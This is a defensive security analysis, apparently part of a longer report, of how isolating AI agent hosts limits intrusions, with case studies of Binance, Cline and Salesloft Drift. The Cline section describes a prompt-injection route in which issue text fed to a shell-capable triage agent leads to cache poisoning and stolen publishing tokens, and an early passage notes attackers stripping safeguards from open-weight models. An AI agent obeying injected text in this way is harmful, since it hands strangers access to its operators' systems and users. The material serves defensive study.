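An intruder can avoid refusals by downloading an open-weight model, running it privately and removing its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models. One of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 and then stalled. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. If the gap has stayed the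 same, open models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will arrive during 2027.

A more capable intruder changes the arithmetic of the company with 200 machines. Suppose a better attacker raises each reachable machine's chance of falling from 2% to 20%. On the flat network, the average loss from the first move rises from about 4 machines to 40. If the agent host can reach only two services, the average loss rises from 0.04 to 0.4. Separation still reduces the average loss by a factor of about 100, but the chance that the intruder takes over at least one service rises from 4% to

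1 − 0.8^2 = 0.36,

or 36%.

The company therefore has more reason to remove connections completely than to rely on the security of the services at the other end. An attacker's skill at exploiting a server makes no difference if the host has no route to it. The router or firewall that blocks the route then needs careful checking, as Zero Energy's did.

The same models can help with that checking. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

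### The speed of real intrusions

Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, published several reports in 2026 on real attacks involving AI agents. The company sells defences against such attacks, so it benefits from the alarm these reports cause.

In September, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an intruder who used autonomous agents to break into a company's network within hours. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the time as under ten hours and notes that the attack exploited only known weaknesses. Unit 42 estimates, without a measured comparison, that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. It corrected its report a day after publication to clarify that the intrusion did not involve ransomware.

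Two reports in November covered more cases. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes intrusions carried out with Cairn, a free agent framework. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns across several platforms in which agents used standard tools and left recognisable traces.

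In *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, Faisal (2026) reports that Dekel and Fakterman counted more than ten campaigns between July and September. The attackers got in through flawed web applications and then handed over to an agent. In one case, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, roughly one every ten seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

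The NCSC, which has no product to sell, reports a similar trend, with a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It adds that none of the weaknesses are new and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The difference is in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

Defences that depend on a person reading an alert work less well against a fast agent. If the alert takes an hour to reach someone, an agent working at the pace of the 140-minute case could run over 300 commands in that time. A connection rule blocks forbidden connections immediately, starting with the first attempt.

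A fast attacker also benefits from an incomplete clean-up. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in. This is another reason to rebuild an agent host completely after an incident instead of removing only the malicious files found.

### The same attack with and without defenders

RAND recommends adding active defenders to tests of this kind, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did so. They ran an attacking agent against several simulated networks, first alone and then opposed by AI agents that secured the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks.

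| Network | Result without defenders | Result with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source test network, 6 machines | All targets captured | None captured |
| Open-source test network, 30 machines | All targets captured | None captured |
| Military-style network | All 16 machines taken over | None taken over |
| Company-style network | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

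For the two open-source networks, the table gives the results of the most effective defence. The effects are large, but the defenders both strengthened the machines and responded to the attacker, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The test on the company-style network also shows how much stolen credentials matter. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace the credentials and locked itself out. As if there were no defender, the attacker still took over 11 of the 13 machines.

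An AI defender also creates a new risk. In one arrangement, a single defending agent had full control of every machine. An intruder who hijacked that agent would control the entire network, so the defender would need stricter isolation than the agents it protects.

Neither AISI's tests nor these experiments measured the effect of segmentation by itself. AISI did not compare either of its company networks with a flat version, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues changed the defenders. To measure the effect of segmentation at an agent host, researchers could start the same model on the same host with the same budget, either on a flat network or with only two permitted connections, and count the machines it took over. Ten runs of each would probably be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Even if segmentation made no difference, a gap at least as wide as three completed attacks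 against six would appear about one time in four.

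## Binance, October 2026: moving between engineers' computers with an internal AI tool

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had a security team defending it. The company says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. But on 29 October, intruders stole about $6.34 billion from Binance after using one of its own AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to two others.

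Binance published an initial report on 3 November. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) notes that the findings are preliminary and that Binance has hired independent experts to review them. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies involvement.

The report calls the three engineers A, B and C. Engineer A maintained the systems behind the exchange's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency. Engineer B was a software engineer looking for a new job, and Engineer C wrote wallet software.

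### Two infected computers

In June, Engineer A searched online for a popular AI coding tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software on Macs. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials.

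By then the intruders knew what A did and who A's colleagues were. That was valuable because few of Binance's engineers have direct access to wallets, according to a person familiar with the theft in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). The intruders would still have this knowledge even if A got a new computer and new passwords.

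*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's account of what followed. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a real job-hunting site. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told B to download a coding test, and B did so on a work computer.

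The test contained malware that ran during setup. It replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version, which took commands from the intruders' server. The security software on B's computer did not detect the malware.

### From the AI tool to the wallets

On 20 October the intruders used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of Engineers A and C. On A's machine they found a token for deploying containers, which let its holder start new programs on Binance's servers. Binance had changed A's credentials in June, so A presumably received this token after that.

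The intruders logged in to C's computer between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October. They used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a malicious script, which gave them access to the service that signs wallet transactions. A blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency, rejects any transfer without a valid signature.

At 20:05 UTC the intruders began to take money. In four minutes they moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five hot wallets, which are wallets connected to the internet. They then took bitcoin, ether and other currencies.

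The deployment system accepted A's credentials even though the intruders were using C's computer. None of the coverage explains why they used that combination. If Binance had tied the token to A's computer, as Microsoft does with tokens on its Cloud PCs, the attempt would have failed. But the intruders had also controlled A's computer and might have been able to work from there.

### What is known about the AI tool

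The published accounts of Binance's report do not identify the tool or specify where it ran, whose permissions it used or how it reached the other engineers' computers. They agree only that the tool was internal and that the intruders used it together with B's computer to compromise A's and C's machines.

There are two weak clues. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which may mean they tampered with the tool instead of only logging in to it as B. Binance also rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, so it probably considered those controls inadequate.

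Several kinds of tool would fit these facts, and each calls for a different defence:

- **A tool that could run commands on employees' computers.** An agent that helps with maintenance might have an account on many machines. If it obeyed B's account without checking whose computer a command was for, the intruders could have used it as a confused deputy.
- **A tool from which computers downloaded something.** The intruders might have altered a script or extension that A and C later fetched. The tool would then have been a shared service, like a package store.
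- **A tool that could search company files and messages.** The intruders might have asked it for a password or key and then logged in to A's and C's computers themselves.

Some of the coverage gives AI a larger role than the known facts support. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first writes that the intruders used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in Constantin's own account of 20 October, it only got them into two developers' systems. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding" (letting an AI write software from loose instructions). Engineer A was installing an AI coding tool in June, but Binance replaced A's computer, and the infection that led to the theft came from B's job interview. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus*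 (2026) is more careful and notes that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

### Why stopping withdrawals did not stop the theft

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, reported no evidence that any private key, the secret that controls a wallet, had leaked. The intruders didn't need a copy, because the signing service would use the keys for them. In this respect the service resembled the credential-holding proxies that companies use with agents.

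Cutting off the compromised machine normally ends that kind of access, but the Binance intruders got around this with EIP-7702. This Ethereum feature lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. The intruders got the signing service to authorise such delegations and could then move assets without using Binance's ordinary withdrawal system.

Binance received an alert about the large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this could not block transfers made under the delegations. During the attack, it had to develop a procedure for revoking the delegations. Its wallets also used a distributed signing system, so staff had no single private key that could cancel them all at once. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

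The delay matters for any company whose agents can create lasting permissions. Staff need a tested way to find and revoke those permissions, as they do for the app approvals that remain after an OpenClaw machine is rebuilt.

By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or roughly 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, though that figure could change with further checks and market prices. On 30 October, Binance had estimated about $3 billion. Frozen assets may not be recovered, but Binance promised to cover customers' losses. Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds. The rest were little-traded currencies that are harder to buy.

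### Which defences would have stopped each step

The table applies four kinds of separation to the sequence. "Per-user permissions" means a tool or token can do only what the particular person and task require.

| Step | Dedicated host | One-way network rule | Per-user permissions | Separate signing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: tampered Homebrew infects A's computer | Only if A had installed the software there | No | No | No |
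| September: coding test infects B's computer | Only if B had run the test there | No | No | No |
| 20 October: AI tool helps intruders reach A and C | Not by itself | Yes, if the tool opened connections to their computers | Yes, if the tool could do more than B was entitled to | No |
| 29 October: new container reaches the signing service | No | No | Yes, if A's token could not deploy containers with access to that service | Yes, if it also kept out containers deployed from ordinary laptops |

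Neither of the first two infections came through the internal AI tool, so isolating that tool would not have prevented them. A separate machine for unfamiliar software might have contained them. If Binance had required engineers to install coding agents on a dedicated host, the June malware would probably have infected that host and collected less information about A's work.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, makes a similar argument about the coding test in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He recommends running unvetted code in a disposable virtual machine, which "costs nothing and removes the entire attack". That is a little too strong because, as with UiPath's design, malware in a virtual machine on B's laptop might still have reached the AI tool over the company network. It would have had much less to exploit,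 provided B had not signed in to any company accounts inside the virtual machine.

The virtual machine also helps only if the employee chooses to use it, and B was interviewing for another job on a company computer. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, therefore recommends controls on what employees can download and run, but concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to restrict without disrupting their work.

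The AI tool played its largest part in the intrusion on 20 October, when the intruders reached it from an employee's computer. Moving the tool to a dedicated host would have protected it from other software and kept employees' files off its machine, but the host would still have accepted requests from that computer.

If the tool pushed commands to A's and C's machines, a rule blocking only connections from the tool to engineers' computers would have stopped it. The rule would not have helped if those machines regularly collected files or instructions from the tool, because they would have opened the connections themselves. If the tool only revealed a password, Binance would have needed a rule blocking connections between employees' laptops.

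Per-user permissions would have protected against more of the possibilities. With them, a request from B's account could not have changed A's computer or files that A would later run, and a search could not have returned A's secrets. These limits fail if the tool checks the permissions itself and the intruders control its code, so another system, such as the login service on each engineer's computer, would have had to check them.

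### The signing service and the deployment system

Putting the signing service on a separate network is the most promising of the four defences because it doesn't depend on how the AI tool worked. Binance could have allowed only a few listed machines to connect to the service, with no route from ordinary laptops.

The intruders did not need a direct route from C's laptop, because they deployed a container that could reach the signing service. A firewall that allowed all traffic from Binance's servers would have let the container connect, so Binance would have had to isolate the deployment system too. It could, for example, have accepted changes near the signing service only from a machine used solely for administration, on which nobody reads email or takes coding tests. The published accounts don't describe the network around the signing service or the exact limits of A's token, but Segal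 calls the deployment permission over-broad.

Requiring two engineers to approve each deployment is another common safeguard. It might have failed here if the two engineers were A and C, since the intruders had taken over both their computers. To prevent that, an approver would have needed to confirm the change on a device that the intruders could not reach through the AI tool.

A shorter-lived token might not have prevented the theft. The theft came nine days after the takeover of A's computer, so a one-hour token would have expired long before, but if the intruders still had access to the computer, they could have waited for the next token. Binance had those nine days to notice the intrusion, and the coverage mentions no alert until the large transfers began.

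Stopping any one of these steps would have blocked the route the intruders took, but they might have found another. Binance shut them out of A's computer in June, and by September they were interviewing B. If the AI tool had been unavailable, they could have tried a fake job offer on A or C. This is a reason to put the strictest boundary around the signing service, which every route to the wallets had to go through.

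### How new the attack was

Segal argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps used a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model", Segal told the newspaper. Segal also describes the theft as the first large incident to raise public questions about what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits from attention to fake interviews, but Segal's argument plays down their role.

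Even the AI step may be less new than Segal suggests. If the tool could run commands on engineers' computers, the intruders used it the way others have long used administrators' software for managing many machines. Security teams usually know such software is dangerous, but a company that introduces an AI tool as a productivity aid may give it similar access without guarding it as closely.

### What Binance changed

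Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It replaced the affected devices, revoked engineers' credentials and tokens, and tightened the risk controls on its wallet services. It also increased security scans of employees' devices and spent more on AI systems that look for unusual behaviour.

Replacing devices and credentials was also the response to the June infection, and it was not enough. The new access controls and the rebuilt wallet system are more promising, but the coverage gives no details of either. It also doesn't report whether the AI tool can still reach employees' computers, or whether an engineer's laptop can still deploy software that contacts the signing service.

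India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, had published advice on AI agents two weeks before the theft. According to Makhana Mornings, it recommends that companies give each agent its own identity and limited privileges, control which network destinations it can contact, and log its consequential actions. Makhana Mornings also suggests revoking an account and testing whether its access ends at every system along the chain.

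Segal also recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report taking a coding test they suspect was malicious. Reporting one means admitting to job hunting, which gives employees a reason to stay quiet, though Segal has no evidence that anyone at Binance did so. An early report from B could have given the security team up to several weeks to isolate one computer before the intruders reached the other two.

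## Cline, February 2026: a disposable machine that shared a cache

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than 5 million installs, available as a code editor extension and a command-line program. The project ran an AI agent on a machine that GitHub created for a single job and then deleted, whereas the intruders at Binance used computers that engineers worked on every day. For seven weeks, anyone with a GitHub account could have used that agent to reach the credentials for publishing Cline. On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of those credentials, probably obtained this way, to publish an unauthorised version.

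### The agent that sorted bug reports

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to give a first response to bug reports that users opened as GitHub issues. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explains that whenever somebody opened an issue, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, started Claude Opus 4.5 and put the issue's title into its prompt. The agent accepted issues from anyone and could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* concedes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

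The agent's other permissions were much narrower. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it could write to issues. The only valuable secret its job received directly was the Anthropic API key used to run the model. Someone who checked only this list might have expected an attacker to be able to vandalise the issue tracker and run up a large bill for model use, but nothing worse.

### Why a build runner looks isolated

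A build runner is a machine that runs one automated job, such as testing a project's code or packaging a new release. GitHub creates a new virtual machine for each job, except on its smallest runners, which are containers on a shared virtual machine. The runner copies the project's code, installs the components the project needs and runs the job's commands. GitHub then discards the runner.

This looks like strong isolation, for the same reasons as a short-lived microVM. The runners for two jobs also don't need to connect to each other and may not exist at the same time. Cline's release job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, when a runner that had sorted an issue the previous afternoon no longer existed, so a firewall between the two would have had no traffic to block.

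Cline's issue-sorting job and nightly release job did share a cache. Downloading a project's components takes time, so GitHub lets one job save them and later jobs restore them. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that whether jobs share a cache depends on the branch, or version of the code, they run on, and not on their purpose. Both of Cline's jobs ran on the main branch.

At the time, any job on that branch could write to the cache, even if its instructions didn't include caching. A maintainer could therefore read the issue-sorting job's entire file without seeing the connection. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but Khan found that an intruder could get around this within a single run.

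The route to the release credentials crossed three boundaries:

1. **From a stranger to the first runner.** An outsider opens an issue, and the agent runs the outsider's code.
2. **From the first runner to the cache.** That code leaves doctored components in storage that the release job also uses.
3. **From the cache to the release runner.** The release job restores the components and runs them on a machine that holds publishing tokens.

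An intruder could do all this without breaking out of a virtual machine.

### Nightly tokens that could publish to everyone

Cline's nightly job publishes test versions for people who want new features early. The job for ordinary releases was better protected, because it did not use the cache and required a maintainer's approval. But the nightly job held three tokens that could also publish ordinary releases.

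Two of the tokens were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, where developers get extensions for their editors. Both sites tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its test and ordinary extensions under the same publisher. The third token was for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which ties a token to a package. Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases of its command-line program.

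The approval rule on the ordinary release job did not protect against a stolen token, because a thief could use the token to publish from any computer without starting that job.

### What Khan demonstrated and what an attacker did

Khan tested the first boundary on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key. The agent ran his code in every attempt. He did not take the release tokens or publish anything. For the rest of the route, he relied on Cline's job files and his experience with the same cache weakness in other projects.

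| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach the company |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing tokens |
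| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX tokens |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline releases a clean version, and minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

The failed jobs are the best evidence that someone else used the route. They showed a trace that Khan associates with Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that someone had tampered with Cline's cache, perhaps using Cacheract, but could not tell whether this was an attacker or another researcher, or whether they had got in through the agent.

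The unauthorised release is evidence that the attack came through the agent, because whoever published it used a token that this route exposed. Cline attributes the release to this route but doesn't identify the issue that started the attack or the person behind it. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* record says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent and the cache.

Cline could have prevented the last step. On 9 February, its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Khan passed on the anonymous warning the next day, but Cline still treated the replacement as complete. The token worked for another eight days.

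Cline also had more than five weeks to act on Khan's first report. The suspicious failures began 30 days after that report, so a prompt response would probably have closed the route before anyone used it.

### What the unauthorised version installed

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and a short script that installed OpenClaw on the same machine as Cline. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that npm recorded about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew support for the version. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated builds also download packages and one person can download a package several times. Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

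Cline calls the added software benign, and OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity low. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells tools for detecting such attacks, is much more worried and warns that OpenClaw's broad permissions could give an attacker a lasting foothold, including on build machines that hold cloud credentials.

None of these accounts reports that anyone later used the unwanted copies of OpenClaw. Likhith also cites a serious OpenClaw flaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script fetched the latest version, so the flaw probably did not apply. Still, Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, and these users had not chosen to install it. No technical barrier prevented the attacker from putting a password stealer in the same script.

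StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within 14 minutes. A user account had published it by hand, and it lacked the signed record that links a package to the source code and job that produced it. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases came from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived proof of identity from a particular job instead of a stored token. Cline says it made trusted publishing the only way to release packages after the attack. Both accounts can be true if Cline had already adopted trusted publishing but left an old token working.

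### Cline's repairs

Cline removed the agent and says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. It removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials. It moved npm publishing entirely to trusted publishing and now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

Removing the cache was probably more important than changing the credentials. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. As atharva (2026) explains in a post for the software company Appwrite, the attackers used a shared cache to get their code into TanStack's release job. Trusted publishing let that job publish to npm without a long-lived token, so the attackers didn't need to steal one.

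Khan also recommended separate package names and a separate publisher for nightly versions, which would have limited the harm from a stolen nightly token to people who had chosen to try test versions. Cline's post-mortem does not list this among its changes.

### Changes at GitHub and npm

GitHub changed its cache permissions for all users on 26 June. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that outsiders can start may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This would have stopped the attack on Cline at the second boundary, because anyone could start the agent by opening an issue.

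The new default depends on who can start a job, not on whose text the agent reads. GitHub still lets scheduled jobs write to the cache, so a nightly job that runs an agent on the day's new issues keeps its write access even though strangers wrote the agent's input. A team can close this gap with a setting that GitHub added in September. Gooding (2026) reports in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* that teams can use the setting to limit each job's cache access to what that job needs.

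GitHub, which also runs npm, has added protections against later stages of such an attack. Since May, maintainers have been able to require a person to approve each npm release with a second login step, so an attacker can't publish with a stolen token alone. Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default, which would have stopped the OpenClaw script, though an attacker could have altered the Cline program instead. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a routine update, much longer than the eight hours for which the bad Cline version was current. UiPath delays its OpenClaw updates for the same reason.

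Cline's mistake was not unusual. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 496 confirmed exploitable flaws from a search of 13,392 automated workflows that use AI. Of these flaws, 343 were previously unknown. In each, an outsider's text could influence the agent or a script that used its output. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws could lead to a release. The paper also covers 1,033 ready-made components for such workflows, of which only 21 had an explicit setting for who may start them. Cline's component had this setting, but the maintainers had set it to allow everybody.

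In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a similar route from the agent that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex towards the release of Codex.

### Listing what outlives the machine

SLSA's *Producing artifacts*, part of a standard for secure software builds, treats a fresh machine and a safe cache as separate requirements. At its strictest level, the build service must create a new environment for every build and prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another uses. Cline's runners met the first requirement but not the second. SLSA's test for a safe cache is that a build should produce the same output with or without it.

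Machines at different trust levels should therefore not share publishing credentials or any storage that the less trusted machine can write to. Sharing a cache can be safe if the release job writes it and the agent only reads it, because an intruder on the agent's machine cannot use it to reach the release job. The cache must contain no secrets, because the intruder can read it.

A team can check its own setup by listing everything that still exists after a disposable host is gone. For each item, it should record which jobs can change it and who uses it next. For Cline before the repairs, the list would have included these entries:

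| What remained | Could the agent's job change or copy it? | Who could use it next |
|---|---|---|
| Component cache | Yes, it could change it | The nightly release job |
| Source code | It could read it but not change it | All jobs, and developers |
| Issues and comments | Yes, it could change them | Maintainers, and any other agent that reads issues |
| Anthropic key | Yes, it could copy it | Anyone with a copy, until Cline revoked it |
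| Published packages | Only after reaching the release job's tokens | Developers who install or update Cline |

The first row is the dangerous one because a job open to strangers could change something that a job with publishing tokens would run. Other projects may have to add rows for attached storage, saved machine images and build artifacts (files that one job deliberately stores for people or later jobs to use). The team should list tokens by what they give access to, since the names of Cline's nightly tokens didn't show that they could publish ordinary releases.

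The team should also test the result. In a copy of the project with no real credentials, it can have the low-trust job try to save a harmless marker file, then check whether the release job receives it. GitHub recommends not using caches in release jobs at all. Following this advice makes releases slower but leaves the team one less row to check.

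## Salesloft Drift, August 2025: a separate host whose credentials worked elsewhere

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pick out likely buyers. Its vendor, Salesloft, ran it on its own cloud servers, so each customer's agent ran on a separate host outside the customer's network. In August 2025, intruders used access tokens taken from Drift to copy data from customers' accounts at other online services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests.

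A sales agent is more useful if it can read and update those records. To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift. Salesforce then issues tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without having anyone's password. Drift sends an access token with each request, and when that token expires, it uses a refresh token to get a new one. After the administrator's initial login, anyone who holds the tokens can use them without going through the login checks.

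Krebs on Security (2025) reports that customers could also connect Salesloft to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its updates, traces the intrusion to March 2025. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's threat-intelligence report, describes what the intruders did with the tokens.

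| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders use Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and explore |
| Date not published | They enter Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and take customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
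| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that the intruders may hold every token connected to Drift; Salesforce blocks Drift |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Salesloft's updates don't explain how the intruders got into the GitHub account or moved from there to the cloud servers, as CyberScoop pointed out in September. A later summary says the intruders used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and took some that Drift's software kept in its settings. One of those may have given them access to the cloud environment. According to TechRadar, the intruders scanned the code and found the Drift tokens directly. Salesloft's version is more credible because it is based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Neither version involves prompt injection, since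 the intruders took the credentials stored behind the chatbot without going through the chatbot itself.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The thieves claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. Their company count is close to Google's, but nobody has confirmed the number of records.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and network company, published an unusually detailed account of its breach. The intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, then spent the following days counting records and studying how support staff handled requests. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and 24 seconds later they deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what they had taken from other logs.

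Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support cases. Larsen and colleagues think the intruders mainly wanted such credentials. After each export, the intruders searched the data for Amazon keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. Cloudflare also searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

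### Two graphs of the same incident

On a graph of the machines and accounts involved, the network connections and the credentials give very different pictures:

Network: Drift's servers ↛ a customer's office network

Credentials: Drift's servers → a customer's Salesforce records → any account whose key appears in those records

The network graph shows no path from the agent host into a customer's office, so by that graph alone, none of the customer's machines were in the host's blast radius. The credential graph shows that the host's credentials gave it direct access to the customer's Salesforce data, and that the same servers had similar access to hundreds of other companies.

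It is less certain that anyone used credentials found in the stolen data to get into other systems. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruders tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know its source, but it may have come from another Drift customer's data. In November, someone stole data from Salesforce customers through another vendor, Gainsight. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the group claiming responsibility said they had used secrets from the Salesloft theft to get in.

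That second arrow could also lead back to the office. Krebs on Security lists VPN credentials among the things the intruders looked for. If an employee had put a working VPN password in a support case, the intruders could have used it to enter the internal network, even though the agent host had no connection to that network.

### The case for treating identity as the boundary

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) argues that companies should shift from "static network blocking to dynamic identity verification". The Drift breach supports this view because, as with the cloud storage token in the earlier example, a firewall around the customer's office could not protect the Salesforce data. The intruders didn't need to run anything on customers' computers, so security software there had nothing to detect. Their requests to Salesforce used valid tokens from an app that an administrator had approved.

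The outcomes for different customers are stronger evidence, because they all used the same agent on the same vendor's servers. Okta, which sells identity software, had connected Drift to Salesforce, and the intruders tried to get into its Salesforce account with a stolen token. Okta says in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to customer data (Sophos, 2025). Elastic found no intrusion in its Salesforce account, but the intruders could get into one email account through Drift's email feature. In each case, the exposure depended on what the token could open and where it worked.

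Okta benefits commercially from this lesson, but its logs showed real attempts, which it matched to the indicators Google published. The same defence protected it in the Gainsight theft. Attackers keep using this route. CyberScoop reports more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts in the Gainsight case, and Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, counts at least five security companies among the victims of the June 2026 breach of a third vendor, Klue.

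### What the separate host still did

Better host isolation at Salesloft might have kept the intruders from stealing the tokens, in which case customers' address rules would not have mattered. Mandiant says such thefts often begin on a developer's workstation or in a code account, where long-lived tokens give access to the vendor's cloud servers.

The separate host also limited the damage. Cloudflare lost support data, but the intruders did not compromise its services or infrastructure. If a customer had run the same agent with the same tokens on an office server, an intruder there could have taken the Salesforce data and then tried to break into other machines on the office network. Similarly, Google found that the email tokens gave access only to the accounts in a company that someone had connected to Drift.

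Separation may also have helped inside Salesloft. Mandiant checked the boundary between Drift and the main Salesloft product and found only limited reconnaissance on the Salesloft side, though this doesn't show how hard the intruders tried to cross the boundary.

Even the rule that protected Okta depends partly on the host's security. Salesforce could distinguish Drift's requests from the intruders' because Drift used a known set of addresses, but the intruders would have passed that check if they had sent their requests from Drift's own servers. They had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and the published accounts don't explain why they used the tokens from elsewhere.

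The two defences reduce different parts of the same risk. Suppose a vendor has a 10% chance of losing its tokens in a year, and a stolen token has a 50% chance of working on the thief's computer. A customer's yearly risk is

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05,

or 5%. Halving either number reduces it to 2.5%. But the vendor's improvement protects all its customers, while an address rule protects only the customer that sets it. With 700 customers, the average loss is 35 a year, which in practice means none in nine years out of ten and about 350 in the tenth. Collecting so many companies' tokens in one place makes the host worth protecting even if each customer also restricts its own token.

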